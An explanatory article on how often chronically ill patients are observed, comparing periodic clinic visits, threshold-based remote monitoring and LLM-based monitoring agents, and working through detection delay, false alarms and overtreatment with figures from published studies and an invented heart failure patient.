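# Continuous monitoring by AI agents and periodic clinic visits in chronic disease care

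## Care by appointment, remote monitoring and AI agents

*About Chronic Diseases*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), broadly defines chronic diseases as conditions that last a year or more and need ongoing medical attention, limit daily life, or both. They include heart disease, cancer and diabetes. People with these diseases usually see a clinician a few times a year and look after themselves in between. Remote monitoring programmes fill part of this gap by sending measurements from the patient's home to a care team. More recently, developers have built software agents on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents can question a patient every day, compare the answers with the patient's history and call in a clinician.

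An invented patient, Joan, illustrates the differences. She is 72 and has chronic heart failure, which means her heart no longer pumps or fills well enough. When this gets worse, fluid collects in her lungs and legs. Her clinic sees her every three months. She is stable at her visit in week 0 but starts to get worse in week 5. According to Spanos, Raptis and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging- and Device-Based Congestion Assessment to Guide Chronic Heart Failure Management*, pressure inside the left side of the heart usually rises first, then water builds up in the lungs, and only after that do patients gain weight, become breathless and decide to seek care. In this example, Joan's pressure rises in week 5 and her lung water in week 6. In week 7 she gains a steady 200 grams a day and starts sleeping on an extra pillow because she cannot breathe lying flat. In week 8 an ambulance takes her to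 hospital, before her next appointment in week 13.

### Visits only

Nothing was wrong with the visit in week 0. In *Quality statement 5* (2011), part of its care standards for England, NICE asks for a review of every adult with chronic heart failure at least every six months, so Joan's clinic already sees her twice as often as the minimum. At each review, a clinician assesses how much the patient can do, whether she is retaining fluid, her pulse, her cognition and her nutrition, reviews her medicines for side effects and any changes needed, and checks her kidney function, iron and haemoglobin. NICE also wants closer monitoring for anyone who has deteriorated since the last review, but this can only help once somebody has noticed the deterioration.

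Between visits, that person is Joan. *Non-Invasive Wearable Technology to Predict Heart Failure Decompensation*, a review of wearable devices, reports that symptoms begin an average of three to seven days before admission, but also that nearly half of patients have had symptoms for more than 15 days. These figures are hard to reconcile and may well come from different studies. Either way, many patients feel worse for days without a clinician knowing.

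The time between visits depends surprisingly little on the patient's disease. Physicians often ask patients to return in three to six months, but *Optimizing Revisit Intervals* (2025) finds little evidence for those intervals. In *Setting the revisit interval in primary care*, Schwartz (1999) surveyed 11 primary care physicians at the end of their visits with 164 patients who had high blood pressure, angina, diabetes or musculoskeletal pain. The most common intervals were 12 and 16 weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the physicians' average intervals still ranged from 4 to 20 weeks. Patient characteristics explained about 18% of the variation, and adding the physician's identity raised that to about 40%. The survey is old and small, but its results strongly suggest that physicians' habits influence scheduling a good deal.

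Limited clinician time is much of the reason patients aren't seen more often. *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (2022) simulated a physician with 2,500 adult patients and found that following every guideline would take 26.7 hours a day, including 7.2 for chronic disease. Sharing the work with a team cut the physician's day to 9.3 hours, which still leaves little room for more frequent visits. In *Survey of Time Spent on Historically Unreimbursed Visit and Non-Visit Work* (Thakore, Etz and colleagues, 2026), 401 clinicians reported having 25 minutes for a routine follow-up and needing 6 to 15 minutes more to cover one extra topic. They also spent about 160 minutes a day on work outside visits, such as answering patients' messages, which payers have historically not reimbursed. Money therefore reinforces the habit of scheduled visits, because a practice could bill for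 a visit but would often have earned nothing for phoning a patient between visits.

### Remote monitoring with fixed rules and nurses

Remote patient monitoring (RPM) means collecting health data from patients outside the clinic, for review by a care team. Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital self-management for chronic disease care*, list blood pressure, glucose, weight, oxygen saturation and symptoms among the data that programmes collect. Much of this is patient-reported data, which here means symptoms, answers and home readings that the patient supplies by speech, text or a connected device. A reading from a connected bathroom scale counts because the patient has to step on the scale to produce it. RPM is no longer a niche service. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, cite more than 13.5 million remote monitoring services between 2019 and 2023 under Medicare,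 the US public insurance programme for older people.

In a common form of RPM, software applies a threshold rule, which raises an alert whenever a reading crosses a fixed limit. A nurse reviews the alerts, calls patients and brings in a physician when needed. For heart failure, the limits come from guidelines. Under the European guideline, a weight gain of 2 kg or more in three days is a reason to alert a professional, while an American guideline sets the limit at more than 0.9 kg in a day or 1.8 kg in a week.

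The response to an alert matters as much as the limit that triggers it. Wang and colleagues outline a programme for high blood pressure in which weekly readings go to a shared dashboard and a pharmacist adjusts the drugs under an agreed protocol. A physician takes over at preset safety limits, and the whole team reviews the patient at three months. The researchers warn that without such a plan, remote patient monitoring may just move clinical work into less visible digital channels. Trials of remote monitoring in heart failure have produced conflicting results on whether it helps.

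Joan's steady gain of 200 grams a day adds up to 0.6 kg in three days and 1.4 kg in a week, which is below all of those limits, so the nurse gets no alert in week seven. In week three, however, Joan weighed herself after lunch in her outdoor clothes, and the reading was 1.2 kg higher than the day before. That triggered an alert under the American one-day limit, and the nurse telephoned Joan even though her condition had not changed.

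### Scoring a warning method

Missed deteriorations and false alarms both have standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of true deteriorations that a method flags. Specificity is the share of cases without deterioration that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. Suppose a clinic follows 1,000 patients for two weeks, 10 of them deteriorate, and its warning method has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

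| | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alert | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The method flags 8 of the 10 patients who are getting worse and raises no alert for 891 of the 990 others. But its PPV is only about 7% (8 of 107 alerts), because a 10% error rate among those 990 patients produces 99 false alerts. PPV depends on how common deterioration is. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were getting worse, the same method would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, for a PPV of 47%.

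Real threshold rules have performed worse than this hypothetical one. Cuba Gyllensten, Bonomi and colleagues (2016), in *Early Indication of Decompensated Heart Failure in Patients on Home-Telemonitoring*, followed 91 patients in Germany and Spain for an average of ten months and divided the records into two-week periods. They counted an alert as true if it came in the two weeks before an admission for heart failure, and as false otherwise. The European rule of 2 kg in three days had a sensitivity of 13%, a specificity of 87% and a PPV of 0.9%. It raised an alert in 13% of the periods before an admission and in 13% of the other periods, so it did no better than chance. The American one-day limit had a sensitivity of 67%, but its specificity was 56% and its PPV 1.4%.

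These percentages rest on very few events. Only 15 admissions had enough earlier weight readings to count, so a sensitivity of 13% means two admissions at most. The scoring is also harsh, because an alert counts as false if the patient really was retaining fluid but recovered without going to hospital. Still, alerts this inaccurate would be a poor basis for running a ward, and a nurse who phones the patient learns things that weight readings don't show.

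### Monitoring agents

A monitoring agent is AI software that repeatedly gathers a patient's data, interprets them in context and decides whether to involve a clinician. *VitalDiagnosis* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design. A small language model summarizes data from a wearable device in a short text. The system then uses fixed thresholds and a model's inference to flag events that need attention, and it schedules routine checks. For each event, a larger model asks the patient a few questions, chosen using stored history, and stops once it has enough information. The system then drafts a provisional assessment. A clinician must explicitly review high-risk proposals, while low-risk ones can be confirmed later. Finally, the system stores what happened so the next exchange can build on it.

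With an agent of this sort, Joan's week seven could go differently. By the fourth day she has gained 0.8 kg without crossing any limit. When asked about sleep in the routine check, she mentions the extra pillow. The stored record shows that she slept flat in week two and that her one earlier jump in weight came from a heavy coat. The agent escalates, which means it passes the case to a nurse and states how soon it needs attention, in this instance the same day. The nurse speaks to the physician, who raises the dose of Joan's diuretic, the drug that clears excess fluid.

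That favourable version depends on Joan answering, thinking the pillow worth mentioning, and getting a sensible interpretation of it. If she blames the hot weather and the agent accepts the explanation, she is no better off than under the threshold rule. Even in the favourable version, nobody learns anything in week five, because neither a scale nor a conversation can detect a rise in pressure inside the heart. An implanted sensor might detect it. Bayes-Genis, Pagnesi and colleagues (2025), in *Remote pulmonary artery pressure-guided management of patients with heart failure*, describe devices in the lung artery that send readings every day, and they rate body weight as a poor guide to early congestion. Spanos and colleagues go further, arguing that by the time weight and symptoms change, the opportunity to raise diuretics outside hospital has largely passed. If they are right, interpreting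 weight more intelligently can help only so much, and an agent's value will depend heavily on which measurements it receives.

A reminder app sends Joan the same message at eight every morning, whatever she answered the day before. A threshold rule responds to data, but a given reading always produces the same alert. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one, so it may ask another question, look up the medication list, wait a day or contact the nurse. The review *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) defines such agents as systems that plan toward a goal, use software tools and adjust their actions to intermediate results.

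Ardic regards memory as useful but not essential to an agent, whereas *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* lists the use of past interactions among the features that distinguish agents. The survey's view seems to fit long-term illness better, because a weight of 82 kg means very little without last week's weight for comparison. In practice the categories overlap. VitalDiagnosis, for example, includes threshold rules and scheduled reminders, so a clinic buying an "agent" would benefit from asking how much of the product goes beyond these.

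### What "continuous" can mean

People use "continuous monitoring" to describe a wide range of practices. A sensor on the skin may take a reading every second. Patients with implanted pressure sensors are meant to send a reading every day, but in one European study that Bayes-Genis and colleagues summarise, they did so on about 78% of days. The blood pressure programme that Wang and colleagues outline uses weekly readings, and many definitions would also include a weekly telephone call. Billing rules are flexible too. Noridian's *Remote Physiologic Monitoring (RPM)*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, lists a new code for 2026 that pays for 2 to 15 days of recordings.

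How often a bodily quantity is worth measuring depends on how quickly it changes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for combining bedside and home sensors, summarises heart rate and blood oxygen over five-minute windows because both can change in seconds. It compares weight with readings from 24 and 72 hours earlier because weight changes meaningfully only over days. Joan's clinic would therefore learn nothing more about her fluid by weighing her every minute.

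An agent may also be available day and night without observing the patient continuously. If Joan weighs herself each morning, the sampling interval for her weight (the time between one observation and the next) is one day, and longer when she forgets. Patients commonly forget. In the study by Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 17 of the 108 people who had a working system at home used it fewer than 30 times.

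### Clinical agents in late 2026

Most of the evidence on clinical agents still comes from outside ordinary care. Ardic (November 2026) found mainly technical validations, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few prospective studies (which follow patients forward in time) in routine practice. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) reached a similar result in *AI agents in clinical practice* by grading individual products on a four-level scale: E0 is no peer-reviewed evaluation, E1 is early tests without effects on patients' outcomes, E2 is prospective studies in clinical workflows, and E3 is randomised or similar trials with outcomes that matter to patients. Of the 29 agents in their catalogue, 20 were at E0 and 9 at E1. The catalogue listed no agent used mainly to monitor chronically ill people at home; most handled documentation, scheduling, billing, diagnosis or research.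 Its examples date largely from 2025, so it may miss newer systems.

The monitoring agent VitalDiagnosis was in pilot studies by January 2026 but had no results to report, and Kim and colleagues tested their agent, Sentinel, on readings that patients had already sent. Randomised evidence does exist for broader packages of care that include AI. Mills (2026), in *Doctor visits leave blind spots. AI is filling them in*, reports on a trial of 150 adults with type 2 diabetes, some of whom used a service from the company Twin Health that models how each person's blood sugar responds to food, sleep, activity and drugs. After a year, 71% of that group had an A1C (average blood sugar over about three months) below 6.5% while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin, compared with 2.4% of those in usual care. The service also included human clinicians, who made the clinical decisions, and the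 trial could not separate their effect from the software's.

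## How the gap between visits hides deterioration

Suppose a clinic sees a patient every T days, and her condition starts to worsen at a random moment between two visits. If that happens x days after the last visit, the clinic next sees her T − x days later. Since x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, the wait averages T/2 days and can be as long as T. With visits every 90 days, the average wait is 45 days.

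Some episodes end before the next visit. A flare-up of lung disease may clear within a week, while worsening heart failure may put the patient in hospital. If visits are T days apart and an episode lasts D days, where D is less than T, a visit will fall during the episode only if the episode begins in the D days before that visit. Those days make up D/T of the gap, so the probability that a visit falls during the episode is D/T. For a seven-day episode and visits 90 days apart, this is 7/90, or about 8%.

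| Time between observations | Average wait | Longest wait | Chance of meeting a 7-day episode |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 365 days | 2% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 180 days | 4% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 8% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 23% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 100% |
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1 day | 100% |

Joan's pressure began to rise in week 5 and she went to hospital in week 8, so her clinic had about 21 days to intervene. If visits are 91 days apart, the chance that one falls within a decline of that length is 23%. All these figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that an observation always reveals a problem that is present. Joan's scale would not have revealed hers in week 5.

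Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can come and go, provides a test of the formula. In *How Often Should We Monitor for Reliable Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Recurrence?*, Charitos, Ziegler and colleagues (2014) used complete rhythm histories from 647 patients with implanted recorders to simulate what occasional recordings would have found. Two of the patients each spent about 20% of the year in atrial fibrillation. One had nearly all of it in a single stretch, and a 24-hour recording on a random day would have detected it with probability 0.23, close to the 0.2 that D/T predicts. The other had some on almost every day, so the probability of detection was 0.9. Problems that come in one block are therefore much easier to miss than problems scattered through the year, even when the total time is the same.

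More recordings help, but with diminishing returns. The review *Detection of occult atrial fibrillation in patients with embolic stroke* describes a similar simulation in 574 patients known to have the condition. One 24-hour recording a year found 31% of them, quarterly recordings found 54% and monthly recordings found 71%. These are probably the same pacemaker patients who make up most of Charitos and colleagues' sample, so the two results aren't independent. Charitos and colleagues also found that many short recordings detected more per day of recording than a few long ones. If that holds for other conditions, a quick check every morning would be a better use of a patient's time than a week of intensive measurement every quarter.

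### What two readings leave unknown

Imagine that Joan had avoided hospital and her clinic had first found the fluid in week 13. Staff would know that she was well in week 0 and unwell in week 13, but her decline could have begun on any day in between. Statisticians call this interval censoring, and it makes causes hard to trace. If she had started a new painkiller in week 4 and gone on holiday in week 9, her physician couldn't tell from the two visits alone whether either happened before her decline began.

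Researchers who work from clinic records have to fill the gaps between readings with assumptions. In *Time spent at blood pressure target and the risk of death*, Chung, Pujades-Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) studied 169,082 people in England with newly identified high blood pressure, who had a median of 1.6 readings a year. To estimate how long each person's pressure stayed at target, the researchers drew a straight line from each reading to the next. If a patient with a target of 140 has a reading of 150 on 1 January and 130 on 1 July, the line crosses 140 at the start of April. The method therefore counts three months of control, although the patient's pressure could have been at target for almost none of the six months or almost all of them. When two consecutive readings are both at target, the method counts the whole period between them as controlled, even if the patient's pressure rose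 above target during that time.

This method put the median patient at target for 2.8 months a year. People with three to six months at target had 75% lower odds of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death than people with none. That difference is probably too large to be just an artefact of the straight lines, but the number of months at target is less reliable.

Regular visits can also mislead if they always fall at the same point in an illness's cycle. Say a man's systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) rises smoothly from 135 in July to 147 in January, then falls back to 135 by the next July. If he has his yearly check-up every July, his chart shows a steady 135 and nobody sees the winter rise. The D/T formula doesn't apply here because it assumes random timing. It would give a yearly visit a 50% chance of falling in the winter half of the year, when the chance for a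 July visit is zero.

Engineers use the term aliasing when observations spaced too far apart turn a real cycle into a false pattern. Visits in January and July would reveal the man's swing, but visits in April and October would not, because his pressure is 141 in both months. Visits every 11 months would be more misleading, because each would fall a month earlier in the year than the last. His readings would climb from 135 to 147 over five and a half years, and his physician could easily mistake that for slowly worsening disease. Monthly home readings would reveal the seasonal cycle within a year.

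### How often patients really attend

Few patients attend at the even intervals that the formulas assume. In *Denominators Matter*, Cocoros, Ochoa and colleagues (2019) analysed the records of 1.8 million patients at three large practices in Massachusetts. They counted the days from each adult's first in-person visit of the year to the next one. The median was 46, 56 or 66 days, depending on the practice.

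That figure is not directly comparable with 90 days, because the count includes healthy adults as well as ill ones, and every kind of appointment. A visit about a sore knee may not reveal a failing heart. The median is also a poor guide to the patients who stay away longest. Of those seen in 2014, 16% to 18% did not return within a year and 9% to 13% within two years, although some of them will have died, moved or changed practice.

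Lokku, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Summarizing the extent of visit irregularity in longitudinal data*, examined the clinic visits of 473 people diagnosed in childhood with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The specialist clinic aimed to see every patient at least once every six months, and more often when the disease got worse. On average, in a six-month window, 39% of patients came more than once, 39% came once and 22% did not come at all.

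Uneven gaps between visits lengthen the average wait from the onset of deterioration to the next visit, even if the average gap stays the same. Suppose a patient's gaps alternate between 30 and 150 days, for an average of 90. Deterioration that starts at a random time is five times as likely to start in a long gap as in a short one. The average wait is then 5/6 of 75 days plus 1/6 of 15 days, or 65 days, compared with 45 if every gap were 90 days. If a clinic with uneven gaps reports only its average interval, its patients' waits will therefore look shorter than they are.

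### Waiting, recognition and treatment

Detection delay ends when someone recognises the deterioration, but the patient is no better off until her treatment changes. The full delay is the time spent waiting for an observation, recognising what it means and changing treatment.

If a man's blood pressure rises permanently midway between two quarterly visits, no one measures the rise for 45 days. If his physician then asks him back in 30 days for a second reading, and another 60 days pass before anyone raises his dose, the total delay is 135 days. Weekly home readings would cut the first wait to 3.5 days on average and the total to about 94 days. If the physician accepted two home readings a week apart as confirmation, the total would fall to about 71 days, most of it the 60-day wait for the dose change.

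More frequent readings shorten the wait for an observation almost by definition. They can also help clinicians recognize deterioration sooner, because several high readings in a row are more convincing than one, but they cause more false alarms too. They do not, by themselves, shorten delays in changing a prescription.

Diagnosis can take far longer than the wait between visits. *Delayed Hypertension Diagnosis and Its Association With Cardiovascular Treatment and Outcomes* (Lu, Brush and colleagues, 2025) identified 311,743 adults in the records of a health system in Virginia and North Carolina who had two consecutive raised blood pressure readings at least 30 days apart. Of these, 45,454 received a diagnosis of high blood pressure only after the second raised reading, and 26,860 of that group waited more than a year for it, making a median of 14 outpatient visits in the meantime. Another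 94,956 people had no recorded diagnosis within five years.

A fifteenth visit probably would not have led to an earlier diagnosis. Lu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not see readings from other clinics, may overlook them on a busy day, or may suspect that the patient's pressure rises only in front of a doctor. Some of the delay may also have been in recording the diagnosis. About 26% of the patients diagnosed more than a year late had a prescription for a blood pressure drug around the time of the second raised reading, so physicians may already have been treating some of them without entering the diagnosis. The researchers propose, among other remedies, software that searches existing records for patients who meet the criteria, which would require no new measurements.

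Treatment often stays the same even when the problem is on record. *A Longitudinal Study Examining Adherence to Guidelines in Diabetes Care* covers 3,864 people with diabetes whose blood pressure stayed above target and who were not yet on maximum treatment. Physicians stepped up treatment for only 895 (23%), of whom 14% waited longer than the study's more lenient time limit. Physicians in this study mostly either acted fairly soon or did not act, and it is not clear that more frequent readings would have changed that.

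### Is delay linked to harm?

Several large studies have found worse outcomes after longer delays. *Optimal Systolic Blood Pressure Target, Time-to-Intensification and Time-to-Follow-up* (Xu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 88,756 British patients with high blood pressure. The study used ten years of each patient's records to measure how quickly physicians responded to high readings, then followed the patients for about three more years, during which 11.3% died or had an acute cardiovascular event such as a heart attack or stroke.

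The fifth of patients whose physicians responded fastest waited less than 1.4 months on average for a new drug or a higher dose. Compared with them, patients who waited 1.4 to 4.7 months had a 12% higher rate of deaths and cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.12), and those who waited more than 15 months had a 25% higher rate. Patients who waited more than 2.7 months to have their blood pressure rechecked after a change in treatment had an 18% higher rate of these events than those rechecked after about three to four weeks.

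Only the figure for rechecking concerns the time between observations. The delay in stepping up treatment was measured from a high reading, so it left out any wait for that reading. The study by Lu and colleagues likewise measured the delay in diagnosis from the second raised reading. Compared with people diagnosed between their first and second raised readings, those diagnosed up to 90 days after the second had a 4% higher rate of heart attack, heart failure or stroke over the next five years. The rate was 11% higher for a delay of 91 to 365 days and 29% higher for a delay of more than a year. The 4% figure is compatible with no effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5% lower to 13% higher.

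These numbers don't establish that delay caused the additional events, because nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response. People who miss appointments may also miss tablets, and a practice that reacts slowly to high blood pressure may also be slow to act on cholesterol. Xu and colleagues adjusted for smoking, deprivation, other illnesses and the supply of prescribed drugs, but records capture these imperfectly. An NHS summary of the paper mentions an editorial that advised caution for much the same reason. The review *What is the evidence base for diagnosing hypertension* nevertheless says that the delays in the British study "resulted in" more events.

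In the British data, after allowing for the two delays, Xu, Goldberg and colleagues found that each extra blood pressure measurement over the ten years was associated with a slightly higher risk, probably because sicker patients see doctors more often. This bias, called confounding by indication, can make frequent visits look harmful even when they help, so the true benefit of a prompt recheck could be larger or smaller than 18%.

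In an example from Lokku and colleagues, one estimate of pneumonia among Kenyan mothers with HIV fell from 2.89% to 1.48% once analysts accounted for the timing of visits.

In the American study, the patients with the longest delays had slightly lower blood pressure and less diabetes than those diagnosed promptly, so they were probably not simply sicker to begin with. But the five-year follow-up began at diagnosis. If early signs of heart trouble prompted some of the late diagnoses, those patients would have entered the study already likely to have an event, and the delay would look more harmful than it was.

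The COVID-19 pandemic came closer to an experiment, because it lengthened the gaps between visits for reasons mostly unrelated to any one patient's health. In *Hypertension control during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Korves, Peixoto and colleagues compared blood pressure readings from 1,648,424 US veterans before and during the pandemic. Veterans whose blood pressure was under control were 7% less likely to remain so at their next reading if that reading came during the pandemic. The difference shrank to 2% after the researchers adjusted for the length of the gap, so they attributed 71% of the pandemic's effect to longer gaps. Before the pandemic, each additional three months between readings lowered the chance of staying under control by about 4%.

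This evidence is decent but has limitations. The average gap leading into the pandemic was more than a year, but the analysis behind the 71% used only gaps of under 12 months. Weight gain, drinking and stress may also have raised blood pressure, and the records contain little information about them. Among veterans whose pressure was already too high, longer gaps during the pandemic were associated with better odds of control, up to about six or seven months. Korves and colleagues speculate that clinics called in the most extreme cases first. If so, urgency again influenced the gaps. The outcome was also a blood pressure reading, and even when the next reading came within a month, 22% of the veterans who had been under control were above the limit. Much of that is probably ordinary variation.

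There is randomised evidence that delay itself does harm, though for much longer delays. Xu, Goldberg and colleagues cite the extension of Syst-Eur, a trial in older people with high systolic pressure. Patients who received active treatment from the start had fewer strokes and cardiovascular complications than those who began it only in the extension. This makes it plausible that shorter delays also do some harm, but a clinic can't use it to decide whether to see people every two months or every four. Trials that assign patients to different visit schedules are better suited to that question.

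### Patients who come in when they feel worse

Many patients seek care before their next appointment, which the arithmetic at the start doesn't account for. Joan's pressure rose eight weeks before her week 13 visit, and two weeks later she began sleeping on an extra pillow. If she had phoned the clinic the next morning, the time between scheduled visits would hardly have mattered.

Patients do find many problems this way. *Long-term follow-up of thoracoscopic ablation in long-standing persistent atrial fibrillation* reports on people who had surgery to restore a normal heart rhythm. Among those without an implanted recorder, doctors found 91.7% of the detected recurrences because the patient came in outside the planned follow-up.

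Some clinics let patients decide when to come. *The Clinical Effectiveness of Patient Initiated Clinics* (Whear, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the trials of this approach. According to a later trial protocol, *Effect of patient-initiated versus fixed-interval telePRO-based outpatient follow-up*, the review included seven randomised trials and found few significant differences in clinical outcomes. The risk of harm was low for people with breast cancer, inflammatory bowel disease or rheumatoid arthritis, and four trials reported savings in clinicians' time or other resources.

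These trials are strong evidence against the view that more scheduled contact must be better. However, they don't show that the two approaches are equivalent, and at least the bowel and joint diseases tend to hurt when they flare up. Results were less encouraging in a randomised epilepsy trial, *Patient-initiated versus fixed-interval patient-reported outcome-based follow-up in outpatients with epilepsy*. Patients who chose when to send in a questionnaire used no less care than those who received one at fixed intervals, and they were no better at managing their condition. The investigators thought patient-initiated follow-up was reasonable for patients who prefer it, but not as a standard for everyone.

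The objection also assumes that people who feel worse will tell someone. *Compliance and Utility of a Smartphone App for the Detection of Exacerbations* (Rodriguez Hermosa, Fuster Gomila and colleagues, 2020) tested this in 116 Spanish patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease usually caused by smoking. Every evening for six months, the patients recorded their symptoms in an app, in entries their own doctors could not see. The researchers counted an exacerbation when symptoms, including breathlessness or a change in phlegm, were worse than usual for at least two days running. Patients did not seek medical help for 163 (62%) of the 262 exacerbations.

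All of these patients had a history of frequent exacerbations, so they knew what one felt like, and they had noticed the symptoms and entered them in the app. They were more likely to seek help when an episode lasted longer or began with more symptoms. That is partly good judgement, and some of the unreported episodes may have been just colds. But scores on a questionnaire about the effects of COPD worsened among patients who reported none of their exacerbations and improved among those who reported all of them. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't show that a phone call would have helped.

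Other studies of lung disease have found similar shares of unreported exacerbations. *New instrument for effective detection of a history of COPD exacerbations* puts the share at about 50% to 67%. In *Development and initial validation of the bronchiectasis exacerbation and symptom tool (BEST)*, a diary study of people whose damaged airways are prone to infection, 44% went unreported. These episodes were milder than the reported ones but still lasted ten days on average, and a visit every 90 days would fall within a ten-day episode only about 11% of the time. A daily question about symptoms may be enough to detect such episodes, since patients already notice the symptoms themselves.

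High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and many episodes of atrial fibrillation cause none either. In the surgical study, doctors detected significantly more recurrences during the first two years in patients with implanted recorders than in those who relied on occasional recordings and their own symptoms. By five years, the two groups had similar totals. Patients were not randomly assigned to recorders, so other differences may have contributed, but the pattern is consistent with doctors detecting many silent recurrences later in patients without recorders.

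## Why frequent measurement can mislead, and how to combine readings

Readings vary even when nothing is wrong, which is probably why some of the veterans in the study by Korves and colleagues went from controlled to high blood pressure within a month. Daily home measurement seems well suited to illnesses that worsen without symptoms, but measuring ten times as often also gives ten times as many chances of a misleading reading.

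The difference between two readings combines lasting change in the patient's condition (signal) with short-term variation and measurement error (noise). Noise is about the same size whether the second reading comes tomorrow or next year, but signal usually takes time to grow. Glasziou, Irwig and Mant (2005), in *Monitoring in chronic disease*, therefore base the interval between tests on the chance that the patient has moved outside the range of ordinary variation. By this reasoning, a test is worth repeating only when true change is likely to exceed the noise.

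Ohde, McFadden and colleagues turned this into a rule in *Diabetes screening intervals based on risk stratification* (2016): a repeat test becomes informative once the variance of true changes between people exceeds the variance of the noise. They applied it to A1C tests from 96,456 healthy Japanese adults. Among those aged 30 to 44, the shortest informative interval was 10.5 years for underweight people and 2.4 years for obese people. Nearly all employed adults in Japan get a free check-up every year, typically including a diabetes test. These intervals don't apply to people who already have diabetes, because their A1C can change much faster.

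The measurement also has to track the disease. Glasziou and his co-authors cite an epilepsy trial in which monitoring blood drug levels brought more patients within the target range, but about the same share stayed free of seizures with monitoring (38%) as without it (41%). *Criteria for monitoring tests were described* (Bell, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) lists this link to outcomes as one of four criteria for choosing a test. The others are how much the result responds to treatment, how large its long-term changes are relative to random variation, and how practical the test is. Weight is easy to measure in heart failure, but it is a weak marker of early deterioration, and a better measurement schedule won't change that.

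### Retesting people whose blood pressure is under control

Rose, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *How often should self-monitoring of blood pressure be repeated?*, analysed signal and noise in home readings from two British trials, HOMEBP (232 people) and TASMINH4 (582 people). They included only people on stable medication and excluded any readings that followed a change in drugs. Participants generally measured their blood pressure for one week a month over a year.

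Average systolic pressure fell by only 0.1 mmHg a month in HOMEBP and 0.2 in TASMINH4. Individual patients' trends varied around those averages with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of typical spread) of 0.6 and 0.7 mmHg a month. Short-term variation within one person was much larger, with an SD of 4.7 and 5.1 mmHg.

The researchers' model assumes that each person's blood pressure drifts at a steady rate, so true differences between people grow in proportion to time. The SD of these differences grows by 0.7 mmHg a month, reaching about 2 mmHg after three months, 4 after six and 8 after twelve, while the noise stays at about 5. The table shows the model's predictions for people whose true pressure starts at 130 and who retest against the British home limit of 135.

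| Months until retest | High result | Truly high | Falsely high | Share of high results that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 15.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% | under 1% |
| 6 | 18.4% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 26% |
| 12 | 25.6% | 16.7% | 8.9% | 65% |

Almost every high result at three months is false, as are about three in four at six months, but most at twelve months are true. Rose and colleagues conclude that people on stable medication whose blood pressure is well below target need to repeat home monitoring only once a year. But in a survey they cite of 341 British general practitioners, 24% used monthly readings and 6% used yearly ones.

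The test is no more accurate at twelve months than at three. Its positive predictive value improves largely because more people have truly crossed the limit by then, some of them months earlier. At least 4.7% already had high pressure at six months, and a yearly schedule would leave them waiting another six months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm of a late dose change compares with that of an unnecessary one, which the study did not measure.

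Yearly checks may also be too infrequent for the people in this table. A person at 130 is only 5 mmHg below the limit, and for patients that close, Rose and colleagues suggest considering a shorter interval, such as six months, especially if their cardiovascular risk is high. Someone who starts at 125 is a better candidate for yearly checks. After six months, only about 1 in 500 of their results would be truly high. After twelve months, 11% would be high, and about half of those would be correct.

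A year may be too long for other patients as well. Most participants took one or two blood pressure drugs, so the result may not hold for people whose pressure stays high despite taking several. It also does not cover the weeks after a change of dose, when Glasziou and colleagues recommend shorter intervals. The participants had training and validated monitors, and people who join trials may take their tablets more reliably than other patients. Season is another complication, because systolic pressure runs about 5 to 10 mmHg higher in winter than in summer.

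An earlier study of clinic readings, *Long term monitoring in patients receiving treatment to lower blood pressure* (Keenan, Hayen and colleagues, 2009), found an even higher ratio of false to true rises. It examined 1,709 people who had had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain and were taking fixed doses of two drugs. The noise in their readings had an SD of 9.7 mmHg. Six months after treatment had settled, there were six false rises of 10 mmHg or more for every true one, and true rises did not become as common as false ones until 21 months.

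The two studies used different limits, so the comparison is rough, but noise probably explains much of the difference. Each clinic result was the mean of two measurements taken five minutes apart. *The importance of experience* (Morris, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that single readings from TASMINH4 participants had a within-week SD of 11.8 mmHg in the first month, so the home figure of about 5 mmHg almost certainly describes the average of a week's readings. Averaging a week's readings seems to have made a retest informative much sooner.

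### How false positives lead to overtreatment

Suppose a man's true blood pressure stays at 130 mmHg all year, and his readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. Each monthly check has a 16% chance of coming out above 135, so the chance of at least one high result in twelve checks is about 87%. If his physician adds a drug after the first high result, the next result will probably be lower, as it would have been without the drug. The man and his physician will naturally credit the drug, and he may take it for years. This tendency for an unusually high reading to be followed by a lower one is called regression to the mean. Glasziou and colleagues cite a study of 99 Dutch patients with apparently raised pressure, whose systolic readings fell by an average of 9 mmHg when they were simply measured again.

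Adjusting the dose after every reading can make a stable blood pressure unstable. Suppose the man's true pressure is constant at 130, and the physician changes the dose after each reading to cancel its deviation from 130, lowering his pressure by 6 mmHg after a reading of 136 and raising it by 3 mmHg after a reading of 127. Because the deviations are only noise, these changes make his true pressure vary with an SD of 5 mmHg, and the SD of his readings rises from 5 to 7.1 mmHg. Keenan and colleagues describe this kind of "ping pong" effect in patients on the blood thinner warfarin and think it may also affect people on blood pressure drugs.

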